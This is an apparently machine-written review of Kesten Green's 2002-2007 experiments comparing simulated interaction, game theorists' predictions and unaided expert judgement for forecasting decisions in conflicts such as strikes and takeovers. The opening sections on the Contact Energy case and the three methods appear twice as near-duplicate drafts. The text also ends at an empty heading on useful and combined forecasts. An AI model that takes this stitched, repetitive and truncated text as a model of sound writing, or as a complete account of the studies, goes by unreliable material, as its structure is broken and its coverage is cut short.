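# Kesten Green's studies of forecasting decisions in conflicts

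## The forecasting problem and what was known before 2002

In a series of studies between 2002 and 2007, the New Zealand forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. A conflict here is a high-stakes dispute among a few parties, such as a strike, a takeover bid or a border crisis, whose outcome depends on their decisions. Green did part of the work with J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Philadelphia, who had run similar experiments since the 1970s. Across the eight main conflicts, students who acted out the dispute reached the real decision 62% of the time. Experts who compared the case with similar past ones by a set procedure, which Green and Armstrong named structured analogies, were right 46% of the time. Experts who only read the case and gave an opinion were right 32% of the time and game theorists 31%, while picking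 an answer at random would have been right 28% of the time.

### The Contact Energy case

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a company that ignored an accurate forecast. In 1996 the New Zealand government moved some of the assets of its electricity monopoly to a new private generator, Contact Energy, and in 1999 it split the rest into three. Contact wanted to know how the generators would behave in the new wholesale market, so its executives played the companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The results conflicted so strongly with the executives' own ideas of how the market should and would work that they ignored them. They then tried game theory. Toby Stevenson, the company's general manager for electricity trading, said it was "no help at all" and that the simulations had been right, "as we were to find out to our cost".

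This is weak evidence, because it is one manager's recollection after the event and Green gives no figures for what the simulations predicted or how closely the market matched them. But it shows why someone might want a controlled comparison, since these people's knowledge of the industry led them to reject the forecast.

### Three ways to predict a decision

Unaided judgement means reading about the conflict and predicting the decision, with no prescribed method. Most organisations work this way. In 1987 Armstrong and two colleagues surveyed 59 practitioners in the International Institute of Forecasters about how their organisations predicted competitors' moves. Green reports that 85% of the organisations used the opinions of people who knew the field, 8% used formal game theory and 7% used role-playing. Members of a forecasting society presumably work for organisations that take forecasting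 more seriously than most, so game theory and role-playing may have been even less common elsewhere.

There are good reasons to distrust the common method. People inside a dispute read the facts in their own favour. When Linda Babcock and colleagues gave identical case material to people playing lawyers for opposite sides, the two sides' estimates of a fair judgement diverged. Outsiders avoid this bias but face other problems. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, argue that conflicts are too complicated to think through realistically, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. Forecasters who struggle with this complexity tend to judge an outcome likely because a similar one comes easily to mind. People also treat their best guess about each early step as a certainty. If a prediction needs four things to happen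 in turn, each with a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is only 24%. Experts seldom get the practice they need to correct this habit, since important conflicts are rare, differ from one another and may outlast the forecaster's time in the job.

Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choice. In the standard approach, an analyst lists the players, their options and what each would gain or lose from every combination of choices, then works out what players pursuing their own interests would do. Working through these steps might counter some of the biases just described. Barry Nalebuff and Adam Brandenburger, who wrote a popular book applying game theory to business, argued that it brings out aspects of a situation that people would otherwise ignore.

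The doubts come partly from game theorists. Martin Shubik, writing in 1975, called the assumptions of the formal theory "peculiarly rationalistic". Players are assumed to compute accurately with almost no effort, know everything relevant about their surroundings, and hold clear goals that stay fixed. Those assumptions may suit chess or backgammon, or even a rough model of a market, but Shubik thought it much harder to capture a family quarrel or the bargaining over a treaty. Later extensions of the theory were meant to account for differing perceptions and emotion, but Green points out that two researchers who wanted to test hypotheses from one of them, drama theory, used role-playing to find out how people would behave.

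Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. A game-theorist forecast in these studies is therefore a prediction by an expert in the field, whether or not the expert built a formal model. Poor scores would show that asking game theorists is a poor way to forecast, but not that the theory itself cannot predict.

In simulated interaction, which the 2002 paper calls role-playing, people play the opposing parties and deal with one another until they reach a decision, which is the forecast. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) explains why this might produce better forecasts than thinking about the problem. One side makes a proposal, the other reacts, the first reacts to that, and each stage adds uncertainty. A simulation lets people carry out this exchange instead of imagining it. Roles also change how people see the same facts. In a 1961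 experiment, people given identical numbers made different forecasts depending on the job title they were assigned.

One objection is that students are not generals or union leaders. Armstrong answers that casting seems not to matter much, though he concedes that the evidence is slight and advises using people somewhat similar to the real parties. He is firmer that a role-play can hardly match a situation involving many parties. Washington and Lee University in Virginia has staged mock political conventions since 1908 to predict presidential nominees, and by 1984 these huge role-plays had named 13 of 18 correctly. But over the period in which opinion polls also existed, the conventions and the polls each got eight of 12 right.

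Armstrong proposed a general hypothesis that the more realistically a method lets forecasters represent a conflict, the more accurate its forecasts will be. Green used it to rank role-playing first, game theory second and unaided judgement last. I find role-playing's first place easy to defend, but game theory's second place less so.

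## The forecasting problem and what was known before 2002

Kesten Green is a New Zealand forecasting researcher whose studies between 2002 and 2007 compared ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. The conflicts were disputes among a few parties with much at stake, such as a strike, a takeover bid or a border crisis, whose outcome depended on the parties' decisions. Green did part of the work with J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Philadelphia, who had run similar experiments since the 1970s. Across the eight main conflicts, students who acted out the dispute reached the real decision 62% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 31% of the time, and experts who simply read the case and gave an opinion did so 32% of the time. Picking an answer at random would have scored 28%. Experts who used a set procedure to compare the case with similar past ones, a method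 Green and Armstrong named structured analogies, scored 46%.

### The Contact Energy case

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, begins with a company that ignored a good forecast. In 1996 the New Zealand government moved some of the assets of its electricity monopoly to a new private generator, Contact Energy, and in 1999 it split the rest into three. Contact wanted to know how the generators would behave in the new wholesale market, so its executives played the managers of the companies in a series of trading simulations. They ignored the results, which clashed badly with their own ideas of how the market should and would work, and then tried game theory. Toby Stevenson, the company's general manager for electricity trading, said that game theory was "no help at all" and that the simulations had been right, "as we were to find out to our cost".

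This is weak evidence, because it is one manager's recollection after the event and Green gives no figures for what the simulations predicted or how closely the market followed. It does show why someone might want a controlled comparison. These people knew the industry, and they rejected the forecast because of their own beliefs about it.

### Three ways to predict a decision

Unaided judgement means reading about the conflict and predicting the decision, with no prescribed method. Most organisations work this way. In 1987 Armstrong and two colleagues surveyed 59 practitioners in the International Institute of Forecasters about how their organisations predicted competitors' moves. Green reports that 85% of the organisations used the opinions of people who knew the field, 8% used formal game theory and 7% used role-playing. Members of a forecasting society presumably work for organisations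 that take forecasting more seriously than most, so formal game theory and role-playing may have been even rarer elsewhere.

There are good reasons to distrust the common method. People inside a dispute read the facts in their own favour. When Linda Babcock and colleagues gave identical case material to people cast as lawyers for opposite sides, their estimates of a fair judgement diverged. Outsiders avoid this bias but face other problems. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, argue that conflicts are too complicated to think through realistically, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. Forecasters who run into this difficulty tend to judge an outcome likely because a similar one comes easily to mind. People also treat their best guess about each early step as a certainty. If a prediction requires four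 events in turn, each with a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 24% chance. Experts seldom get the practice that would correct these errors, because important conflicts are rare, differ from one another and may last until the forecaster has changed jobs.

Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choice. In the standard approach, an analyst lists the players, their options and what each player would gain or lose from every combination of choices, then works out what players pursuing their own interests would do. Following these steps might counter some of the biases just described. Barry Nalebuff and Adam Brandenburger, who wrote a book applying game theory to business, argued that it helps people see aspects of a situation they would otherwise ignore.

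The doubts come partly from game theorists themselves. In 1975, Martin Shubik called the assumptions of the formal theory "peculiarly rationalistic": players compute accurately with almost no effort, know everything relevant about their surroundings, and have clear, fixed goals. These assumptions may suit chess or backgammon, or even serve as a rough model of a market, but Shubik thought it much harder to capture a family quarrel or the bargaining over a treaty. Later extensions of the theory were meant to account for differing perceptions and emotion, but Green points out that two researchers testing hypotheses from one of these, drama theory, used role-playing to find out how people would behave.

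Green defined the game theory method as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. A game-theorist forecast in these studies is therefore a prediction by an expert in the field, whether or not the expert built a formal model. Poor scores would show that asking game theorists is a poor way to forecast, but not that the theory itself cannot predict.

In simulated interaction, which the 2002 paper calls role-playing, people play the opposing parties and interact until they reach a decision, which is used as the forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, explains why this might work better than thinking about the problem. One side makes a proposal, the other reacts, the first responds, and each stage adds uncertainty. In a simulation, this exchange actually takes place, so nobody has to imagine it. Roles also change how people see the same facts. In a 1961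 experiment, people given identical numbers produced different forecasts depending on the job titles the experimenters had assigned them.

According to Armstrong, it seems not to matter much that students play the parts of generals or union leaders, though he concedes that there is little evidence either way and advises using people somewhat similar to the real parties. He also expects the method to lose its advantage when many parties are involved, because a role-play can hardly match such a situation. Washington and Lee University in Virginia began staging mock political conventions, which are huge role-plays, in 1908 to predict presidential nominees. By 1984 they had named 13 of 18 correctly, but over the period in which opinion polls also existed, the conventions and the polls each got eight of 12 right.

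Armstrong proposed a general hypothesis that the more realistically a method lets forecasters represent a conflict, the more accurate its forecasts are likely to be. Green used it to rank role-playing first, game theory second and unaided judgement last. The hypothesis readily supports putting role-playing first, but its support for putting game theory second is less clear, because Green says that users of game theory must assume they can remove most of a conflict's complexity and still predict it. It is debatable whether such a model is more realistic than the picture an attentive reader forms of the conflict, and neither researcher measured realism separately from accuracy.

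### Armstrong's experiments

By 2001 Armstrong had results for five real conflicts. For most of them, four people came to an 80-minute session and formed two pairs at random. They handled one conflict as "experts", a loose label since the same people handled a different conflict as role-players. As experts, they read the case and agreed on the most likely decision from a list. In the role-play, each pair took one side, prepared for 20 minutes and then met the other pair across a conference table. Afterwards each person wrote down what the group had decided or, if time had run out, what it would have decided.

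| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement, % correct (forecasts) | Role-playing, % correct (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panalba Drug Policy | 20 | 34 (64) | 76 (83) |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 3 (37) | 75 (12) |
| Artists Protest | 17 | 3 (31) | 29 (14) |
| Journal Royalties | 25 | 12 (25) | 42 (24) |
| 55% Pay Plan | 33 | 27 (15) | 60 (10) |
| Average, each conflict counting equally | 25 | 16 (172) | 56 (143) |

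Role-playing was more accurate every time. Panalba supplied more than half of the role-play forecasts, but this does not explain the gap in accuracy, because the averages weight each conflict equally. The case is still odd, because nobody played the regulators or the patients. Groups played the board of the drug company Upjohn, which had to respond to a recommendation that its drug Panalba be taken off the market. None of the 83 boards withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people with no assigned role what they themselves would do, 2% chose that course.

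Armstrong tested whether the information in the role descriptions explained the improvement. He gave the descriptions to 48 pairs of people, who discussed the Distribution Channel or Artists Protest case from the decision makers' point of view and made a prediction. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles, so in those two conflicts, at least, the improvement came from the interaction.

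On Distribution Channel, 3% of unaided forecasts were right, where random picking would have got 33%. Ignorance alone would not produce a score so far below chance, so the description must have pointed most readers firmly towards the wrong answer. Armstrong himself warns that researchers working with past events may choose ones with surprising endings, on which opinion is bound to do badly. The ending of Journal Royalties, a negotiation between a journal's editors and its publisher, surprised Armstrong himself. He was one of the negotiators and confidently expected an agreement, but the two sides did not reach one.

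This worry applies least to the 55% Pay Plan, a 1982 dispute between American football players and team owners, because the forecasts came before the outcome. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction of a strike on July 8, well before the players walked out, while an insurer was selling policies on the assumption that a strike was much less likely. However, Armstrong describes three options and says that 60% of role-plays led to a strike, while Green uses the same 60% but lists four options, of which only a long strike counts as correct. If the figure includes strikes of any length, it is not comparable with forecasts that also had to get the length right.

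### The missing test of game theory

None of these experiments involved game theorists. Armstrong had challenged several to take part in a comparison, but none accepted. The existing research mostly tested game theory against laboratory games. Armstrong and a colleague had found two studies of negotiation, but the negotiations to be predicted were themselves role-plays. Such work relies on role-players behaving like real negotiators, so it cannot show which method better predicts real negotiations.

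Green searched the Social Science Citation Index from 1978 to July 2001 for articles on game theory and forecasting or prediction. Eleven contained evidence on predictive accuracy, and a few concerned real conflicts. One article reported that game-theory models explained competition between firms better than models that ignored strategy. Another reported that a game-theory model of how companies respond to a new rival fitted the evidence better than one alternative. Neither compared game theorists' forecasts with forecasts that someone might reasonably have obtained another way.

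Green also e-mailed 474 addresses he had already used to recruit game theorists for his own experiment, asking for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts. He got 18 replies, several of them automatic. Steven Brams, a political scientist, pointed to his own work on Northern Ireland and said that its predictions had mostly been correct. Green did not count this as substantive evidence, and no one sent a direct comparison. Together with the literature search, the lack of evidence in the replies makes it unlikely that Green had overlooked a well-known test, although a low response to an e-mail appeal proves little by itself.

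### The nine conflicts

Between 2002 and 2007 the studies used nine conflicts. Four came from Armstrong's experiments of 1977 and 1987, and Green wrote up two more for the 2002 paper. He added the last three in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), where he also dropped the Panalba conflict because the opposing parties never met.

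| Conflict | Question | Options | Actual decision | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | How will the government end a museum sit-in by artists who want more support? | 6 | It gave in to their demands | Armstrong, 1987 |
| Distribution Channel | Will a supermarket chain agree to help sell a maker's appliances? | 3 | Yes, long term | Armstrong, 1987 |
| 55% Pay Plan | Will football players strike for 55% of revenue, and for how long? | 4 | A long strike | Armstrong, 1987 |
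| Panalba Drug Policy | What will a drug company do about a harmful product? | 5 | Kept selling it and fought the ban | Armstrong, 1977 |
| Zenith Investment | How many plants using costly new technology will a steelmaker buy? | 3 | Two | Green, 2002 |
| Nurses Dispute | Will nurses get 7%, accept 5% or compromise? | 3 | A compromise | Green, 2002 |
| Personal Grievance | How will mediation over the grading of an employee's job end? | 4 | Two or three options partly fit | Green, 2005 |
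| Telco Takeover | How will a hostile bid for a telephone company end? | 4 | The bidder bought only the mobile business | Green, 2005 |
| Water Dispute | Will the upstream country release water, or will its neighbour bomb the dam or declare war? | 3 | It released more water | Green, 2005 |

Forecasters worked from short written accounts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, kept the accounts to two pages at most and disguised cases that people might recognise. They renamed the Netherlands "Histavia" in the case of the artists' sit-in. The Water Dispute, in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over the Euphrates in 1975, took place between "Deltaland" and "Midistan". The researchers threw out answers from anyone who correctly identified a case.

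Giving the forecasters a list of possible decisions made their task easier. Green acknowledges that he and Armstrong drew up the lists after the conflicts were over, except for the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute. Someone facing a live crisis has to think of the possible decisions first, and may leave out the one that is eventually made.

### Accuracy, chance and error reduction

Accuracy is the percentage of forecasts that chose the decision the parties made. Chance is the accuracy expected from picking at random, which is 33% with three options, 17% with six, and 28% on average over the eight conflicts excluding Panalba. The studies usually calculate accuracy for each conflict and then take a plain average, so a conflict with 80 forecasts counts no more than one with ten. Error reduction is the fall in the percentage of wrong forecasts from one method to another, divided by the first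 method's percentage.

In an invented example, one conflict has four options and another has two, so chance accuracy averages 37.5%. Readers using unaided judgement get 8 of 40 forecasts right on the first conflict (20%) and 6 of 10 on the second (60%). Their accuracy is the average of those two percentages, 40%, which is barely above chance, although only 14 of their 50 forecasts (28%) are right. Role-players get 5 of 10 right on the first and 9 of 10 on the second, for an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy is therefore 30 percentage points higher with role-playing, while the error reduction is 50%, because the average error rate falls from 60% to 30%.

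## The 2002 experiment and the commentaries on it

Green wanted to find out how well game theorists forecast, so he added their predictions to those Armstrong already had for other methods. The 2002 paper covers six conflicts, four of them from Armstrong's experiments. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 147 of the 207 unaided forecasts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. All 99 game-theorist forecasts were new.

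Nobody assigned people to methods at random, and on four of the conflicts most of the forecasts from the other methods were years old. Green could check the effect of this only for unaided judgement. The 17 new forecasts he collected on three of Armstrong's conflicts averaged 19% correct, compared with 13% for Armstrong's forecasts.

### Recruiting the game theorists

Green e-mailed 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society and readers of a newsletter on dynamic games. In the subject line, he described the research as using game theory to predict the outcomes of conflicts. He attached five of the six cases, each with descriptions of the conflict and of every role, and a list of possible decisions. Recipients could take as long as they liked, but Green asked them not to discuss the cases with anyone. He offered no money and told them that he would publish their names, though not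 who had made which prediction.

Twenty-one people sent back at least one completed questionnaire. Another 95 refused, 72 of them because they were too busy, and 51 promised to help or asked for more information but sent nothing. Only ten people objected to the task itself, four because they wanted more information and six because they thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems. One of the six said that the aim of such work was to help a player act in his own interests, "not to predict what shall happen here". Nine of the 21 participants skipped at least one case, which left 85 usable forecasts. A year later, 14 of the 21 also forecast the Nurses Dispute.

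The response rate of below 4% is less of a problem here than it would be in an opinion poll, because a company looking for a game theorist would also end up with one who was willing to try. Most of the people who doubted that game theory applied also declined to take part, which should have raised the game theorists' score if it had any effect.

The unaided judges were mostly students with no special knowledge of conflicts. Those who read the Zenith case spent an average of 15 minutes on it, while the game theorists spent nearly 40 minutes on each of their cases. So if the game theorists did better, it might be because they were older, knew more about conflicts or tried harder.

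### Inside the Zenith simulation

The Zenith case is based on an investment decision at British Steel that a Granada Television documentary followed in the 1970s. Senior managers with conflicting interests had to decide whether to buy two new plants, one or none. A professor who had worked at British Steel for one of the managers in the film thought Green's description was accurate.

Green divided 170 university students into 17 groups of ten. Each student received one role, such as chairman, finance director or chief planner, and read about it before reading about the conflict. The students put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The chairman then set a time and place for a meeting of the company's policy committee, and Green encouraged the managers to talk privately beforehand. The students could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the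 description.

Ten of the 17 groups (59%) bought two plants, as the real committee did. Five of the 17 groups came from an organisational behaviour class and had little more than half an hour, which some of the students complained about. Four groups from a law class had a full hour. Green paid the members of the last eight groups NZ$25 each and matched them to their roles, making "natural leaders" the chairmen and giving the finance and planning roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups were right, compared with five of the other nine, so the matching had no obvious benefit, though 17 groups are too few to rule out a moderate one.

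Most of the game theorists got this case wrong. More than half (56%) predicted that the company would buy no plants, and only 22% predicted two. Perhaps so many expected no purchase because the committee was divided and the bill was large.

The Nurses Dispute worked in much the same way, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator in each of 22 groups. If the two sides had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as the law required in the real dispute. Eighteen groups got the outcome right. Two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators, were still arguing after an hour and a half, but both chose the correct outcome when Green asked how their talks would have ended.

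### Accuracy by conflict

| Conflict | Role-playing, % correct (forecasts) | Game theorists, % correct (forecasts) | Unaided judgement, % correct (forecasts) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panalba Drug Policy | 76 (83) | 84 (19) | 34 (68) | 20 |
| Nurses Dispute | 82 (22) | 50 (14) | 68 (22) | 33 |
| Distribution Channel | 75 (12) | 31 (13) | 5 (42) | 33 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 60 (10) | 29 (17) | 27 (15) | 25 |
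| Zenith Investment | 59 (17) | 22 (18) | 29 (21) | 33 |
| Artists Protest | 29 (14) | 6 (18) | 5 (39) | 17 |
| Average of all six | 64 (158) | 37 (99) | 28 (207) | 27 |
| Average without Panalba | 61 (75) | 28 (80) | 27 (139) | 28 |

Game theorists were more accurate than unaided judgement by nine percentage points on average, and Green concluded that game theory can improve forecasts of conflicts. But the advantage depends entirely on Panalba, where 16 of the 19 game theorists were right. On the other five conflicts they did no better than random guessing, and their gain on Distribution Channel was roughly offset by their losses on Zenith and the nurses' conflict.

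The game theorists' 31% score on Distribution Channel included full credit for an answer that allowed for either of two other answers on the list, only one of which was correct. In 2005 Green gave that answer half credit instead, which cut their score on that conflict to 23% and their average over the five conflicts to 26%.

Green explained the game theorists' success on Panalba with an argument from the economist Herbert Gintis, who held that people behave like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but often behave differently when they deal with one another directly. The drug company's board was pursuing its own interests against consumers it did not deal with directly, whereas the other five conflicts involved parties with continuing relationships. This explanation fits the results but rests on one conflict. A simpler possibility is that the game theorists had a low opinion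 of drug companies, which would have been enough to produce the right answer. One game theorist who refused to take part complained that a case, presumably Panalba, seemed to call for opinions on company ethics.

A wrong forecast can still be useful, so Green also scored each method on whether its set of forecasts would have led a manager to expect the real decision. Each conflict was worth between −2 and 2 points. On the 55% Pay Plan, 88% of game theorists predicted a strike but split evenly over its length, so they scored zero. They scored −2 on Zenith. Their total was 2 out of a possible 12, while role-playing scored 10.5. Green devised the scale and judged which wrong answers were close to the right one, but changing a few of those judgments would not close the gap.

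### Six conflicts, 464 forecasts

Green treated every forecast as independent in his significance tests. The percentages in the table imply that 37 of the 99 game-theorist forecasts were right, as were 52 of the 207 unaided forecasts. A chi-squared test on those totals gives a statistic of 4.3. The probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference is 0.04, which is significant by the usual standard.

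Forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together. All 19 game theorists who forecast Panalba read the same two pages or so, and if something in those pages suggested the right answer to game theorists, it would have helped most of them. Asking another hundred would give a more precise figure for Panalba but would not show how well game theorists would do on the next conflict. Each game theorist also made about five forecasts, so even forecasts of different conflicts were not fully independent.

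Pooling also lets the mix of conflicts affect the result. Panalba accounts for 53% of the role-play forecasts but only 19% of the game theorists'. Without it, the game theorists were right in 21 of 80 forecasts and the unaided judges in 29 of 139. The same test on these figures gives a statistic of about 0.6, far from significant.

The sample size for judging which method will do better on a new conflict is six. Game theorists beat unaided judgement on four of the six conflicts, twice by less than three points, and a fair coin has a 34% chance of landing heads at least four times in six tosses. The evidence for role-playing over game theory is better. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary in the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Armstrong (2002) compared the two methods conflict by conflict with a Wilcoxon test, which takes account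 of the direction and relative size of each difference. His test gave a probability of 0.03, whereas Green's pooled test had given one below 0.001. Even if role-playing had won on all six conflicts, the probability would have been 0.016, so six conflicts could not have produced very strong evidence. The calculation also assumes that these six are a fair sample of conflicts in general, which nobody can show.

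### Did the game theorists use game theory?

More experienced game theorists were not more accurate. Those with under five years in the field got 39% of their forecasts right, those with five to ten years 40% and those with more than ten 33%. Spending more time on a forecast also made little difference. Forecasts that took up to 25 minutes were right 36% of the time, compared with 40% for those that took more than 40 minutes. Each group contained 20 to 43 forecasts, too few to detect a small benefit from experience or extra time.

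Green also asked the game theorists how they had reached each prediction. Five economics students who had studied some game theory scored the answers from 0 to 10, without knowing that game theorists had written them. The answers averaged 2.6 for evidence of game-theory knowledge and 2.2 for evidence that the forecaster had applied it. The low scores are not surprising, since the answers were brief and the game theorists had no reason to prove their expertise to Green, who had approached them as experts.

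Of the 33 forecasts with a knowledge score of 3 or higher, 48% were right, compared with 33% of the 64 with lower scores. The 15-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.20), but it is larger than the game theorists' whole advantage over unaided judgement, so Green's data do not rule out that explicit game theory helps. The gap for application scores was only five points, and the students' scores were too inconsistent with one another to be much use.

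In 2005 Green acknowledged having no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. He wondered why they would not have built one if it would have made their forecasts more accurate. One likely reason is that they were unpaid volunteers who spent 40 minutes on a case. A client who commissioned a model would get something different from the forecasts these volunteers made.

### Armstrong's commentary and his part in publication

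Armstrong had an interest in the paper's success because he and his colleagues had supplied nearly three-quarters of its role-play and unaided forecasts, and the results supported his hypothesis about realism. Armstrong discloses that he received a draft from Green in July 2000 and expected reviewers to reject it, partly because it challenged existing beliefs. With the permission of the journal's editor, Jan de Gooijer, he told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers.

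Because the paper was promised acceptance before the reviews came in, its publication is weak evidence that independent experts found the study sound. The reviewers could still ask for changes, though, and Armstrong deserves credit for disclosing the promise. Green also put his materials online, where anyone could check them.

Armstrong argued that the design favoured game theorists. They had volunteered, presumably wanted game theory to do well and knew their names would appear in print, while many of the students were a captive audience in class. He proposed giving the same cases to several hundred adults who had similar backgrounds but were not game theorists. This is a good criticism of the comparison with unaided judgement, and it suggests that even the nine-point advantage may have had nothing to do with game theory.

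Armstrong also removed Panalba from the averages, arguing that role-playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact, and suggested calling the method "simulated interaction". His reason is sensible, but he gave it after seeing the results, and removing Panalba happened to remove the game theorists' one success. A year earlier he had counted the same case as evidence for role-playing. Role-playing still leads by 27 points with Panalba included, compared with 33 without it. Armstrong then dropped each of the other five conflicts in turn, and role-playing made between 42% and 54% fewer errors than the game theorists each time.

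Armstrong described game theory as the most expensive method, but Green had found that one game theorist's forecast costs about as much as a role-play with six students, assuming that a student's hour costs a sixth of an expert's. On that basis, ten forecasts by either method cost the equivalent of roughly 50 hours of expert time, most of it spent writing up the case.

### The other commentaries and Green's reply

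According to Green's later summary, two commentaries, Goodwin's *Forecasting games* (2002) and Erev, Roth and colleagues' *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* (2002), raised the possibility that game theorists can forecast some types of conflict better than others. This was hard to dismiss, because there were only six conflicts and the results for Panalba were so different from the rest. Green designed his 2005 experiment to test it. In the abstract of *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), his reply published with the commentaries, Green maintained that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his preference for role-playing. He did accept that forecasts for more conflicts would allow greater confidence.

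The same researchers later renamed the "predictive value" in the title of the Erev commentary the "equivalent number of observations". It is the number of earlier pairs of players whose average behaviour would predict a new pair's behaviour as accurately as a given theory does. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, applied the measure to 40 randomly generated games in which one player's win was the other's loss. Each pair played its game 500 times, at four cents a win. The standard equilibrium prediction, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, was worth less than one observation over the full 500 rounds. Simple models in which players learn from the results of their past choices were worth just over 37 observations in the first 100 rounds.

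These findings make Green's results less surprising. In the laboratory too, observing how people acted gave better predictions than the textbook calculation, though the aim there was to predict the behaviour of other laboratory players. The learning models show, however, that some mathematical models of strategic behaviour can predict better than a fair amount of observation. But they need many rounds of play to learn from, and a hostile takeover happens once. Erev and colleagues also warned that games hand-picked by researchers cannot show how accurate a theory is on average, and the same limit applies to Green's six hand-picked conflicts.

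According to a blog summary of his commentary, *behavioral decision making forecasting* (2014), Hersh Shefrin argued that role-playing might work because role-players reproduce the biases of real decision makers, which conventional game theory leaves out. His example was an auction for a dollar in which the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Someone who has bid 99 cents and faces a rival bid of a dollar will lose 99 cents by stopping, but only one cent by winning at $1.01. The rival then faces the same choice. In one session at Harvard Business School, the bidding reached $3.10 before the experimenters stopped it. Shefrin preferred to forecast with a game-theory model that allowed for such biases, but nobody had tested such a model on Green's conflicts.

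Wright (2002), in *Game theory, game theorists, university students, role-playing and forecasting ability*, looked at expertise instead. According to a 2016 blog summary under the same title, Wright drew on a review of 20 studies of expert judgement, in which experts had performed well in six and poorly in nine, with unclear results in five. Experts tended to do well when the task lay within their professional experience and good judgement in that field could be learned. For game theorists, one-off conflicts meet neither condition well. Wright suggested that everyone has some experience of quarrels and how they end, but sees its relevance only once immersed in a role. This is consistent with Armstrong's earlier finding that reading the role descriptions without acting them out did not help. If Wright's suggestion is right, older role-players should do better than students, but the two groups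 of experienced people in the Nurses Dispute are far too few to test that.

According to the same summary, Gary Bolton objected that role-playing itself depends on game theory, because designing a role-play takes some knowledge of it. The designer does have to decide who the players are, what they want and what they can do, and a game theorist begins with the same questions. But in describing how he prepared the Zenith and nurses cases, Green mentions only a documentary, the principal negotiators and people who checked the descriptions. The game theorists also received the same role descriptions as everyone else, so they too had any strategic insight the design contained.

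Some game theorists held that prediction was never the purpose of game theory. Green replied that its other uses may be ill founded if it cannot be used to forecast. His argument is persuasive when a game theorist recommends a move because of how the other side will respond, since the advice is then only as good as the prediction. It is less persuasive when game theory is used as a checklist of things to consider, which is roughly how one person who declined to take part described its practical value. Green also invited advocates of game theory to repeat the experiment. Bolton, at least, later supplied forecasts for the 2005 study.

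## The 2005 retest and the 2007 study of structured analogies

Two of the 2002 commentaries suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green reasoned that game theorists who had already tried to predict real conflicts were the most likely to know which types. He had found five studies of such predictions in his earlier search. Two dealt with civil conflicts, one in Northern Ireland and one over Jerusalem. The other three dealt with established firms' responses to a new competitor, resources that several parties share, and a few competitors who knew one another well and had continuing dealings.

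Green then added three conflicts. The Water Dispute was over a shared river. He classed Telco Takeover as a new competitor's entry into a market. In Personal Grievance, a long-serving employee of a New Zealand students' association challenged her pay grade, which Green classed as a dispute within a continuing relationship.

He also sorted the five earlier conflicts into these types, and some of them fit badly. For example, he classed Distribution Channel as market entry, although the appliance maker was asking the supermarket for a partnership and did not compete with it. Letting the game theorists pick the conflicts they thought they could forecast would have been a more direct test.

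### Results for eight conflicts

Ten game theorists took part, eight of whom had also forecast for the 2002 paper. They made seven or eight forecasts of each new conflict, and ten groups of students role-played each one. The game theorists averaged 39% on the new conflicts, compared with 26% on the old ones, which gives the objection some support. But their scores ranged from 75% on the Water Dispute to 0% on Telco Takeover, and students who only read the cases did nearly as well. Unaided judgement averaged 38% on the same three conflicts when Green added student forecasts from his work with Armstrong.

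Across all eight conflicts, 101 forecasts by game theorists were 31% accurate, the same as 354 unaided forecasts by students, while 105 simulated interactions were 62% accurate. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict specialists how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 30% for novices' unaided judgement, 40% for simulated interaction with novices and 50% for game theorists. Green left out answers below 28%, the level of chance, so the medians exclude any opinion that game theorists do worse than guessing.

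On Artists Protest, one of 17 game-theorist forecasts was right, an error rate of 94.1%. Four of 14 role-plays were right, an error rate of 71.4%. Role-playing therefore lowered the error rate by 22.7 points, a reduction of 24%. On Distribution Channel, the error rate fell from 77% to 25%, a reduction of 68%. These were the smallest and largest reductions among the eight conflicts, and the average was 47%.

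Simulated interaction beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any one conflict, and the probability of simulated interaction winning all eight would be (1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.004. Green's permutation test gives the same probability, because only one of the 256 ways of assigning the eight differences to one method or the other favours simulated interaction as strongly as the actual results do.

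The probability is the smallest this test can give for eight conflicts, but five of the eight wins were already in the 2002 paper. The three new conflicts alone could not have produced a probability below 1/8. They do show that the earlier result was not limited to the first five conflicts.

Green also considered whether researchers tend to pick conflicts that are unusually hard for game theorists. If so, the advantage of simulated interaction should shrink on the easier conflicts, but the error reduction was 49% on the four that game theorists found easiest and 45% on the four they found hardest.

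### Useful forecasts and combined forecasts

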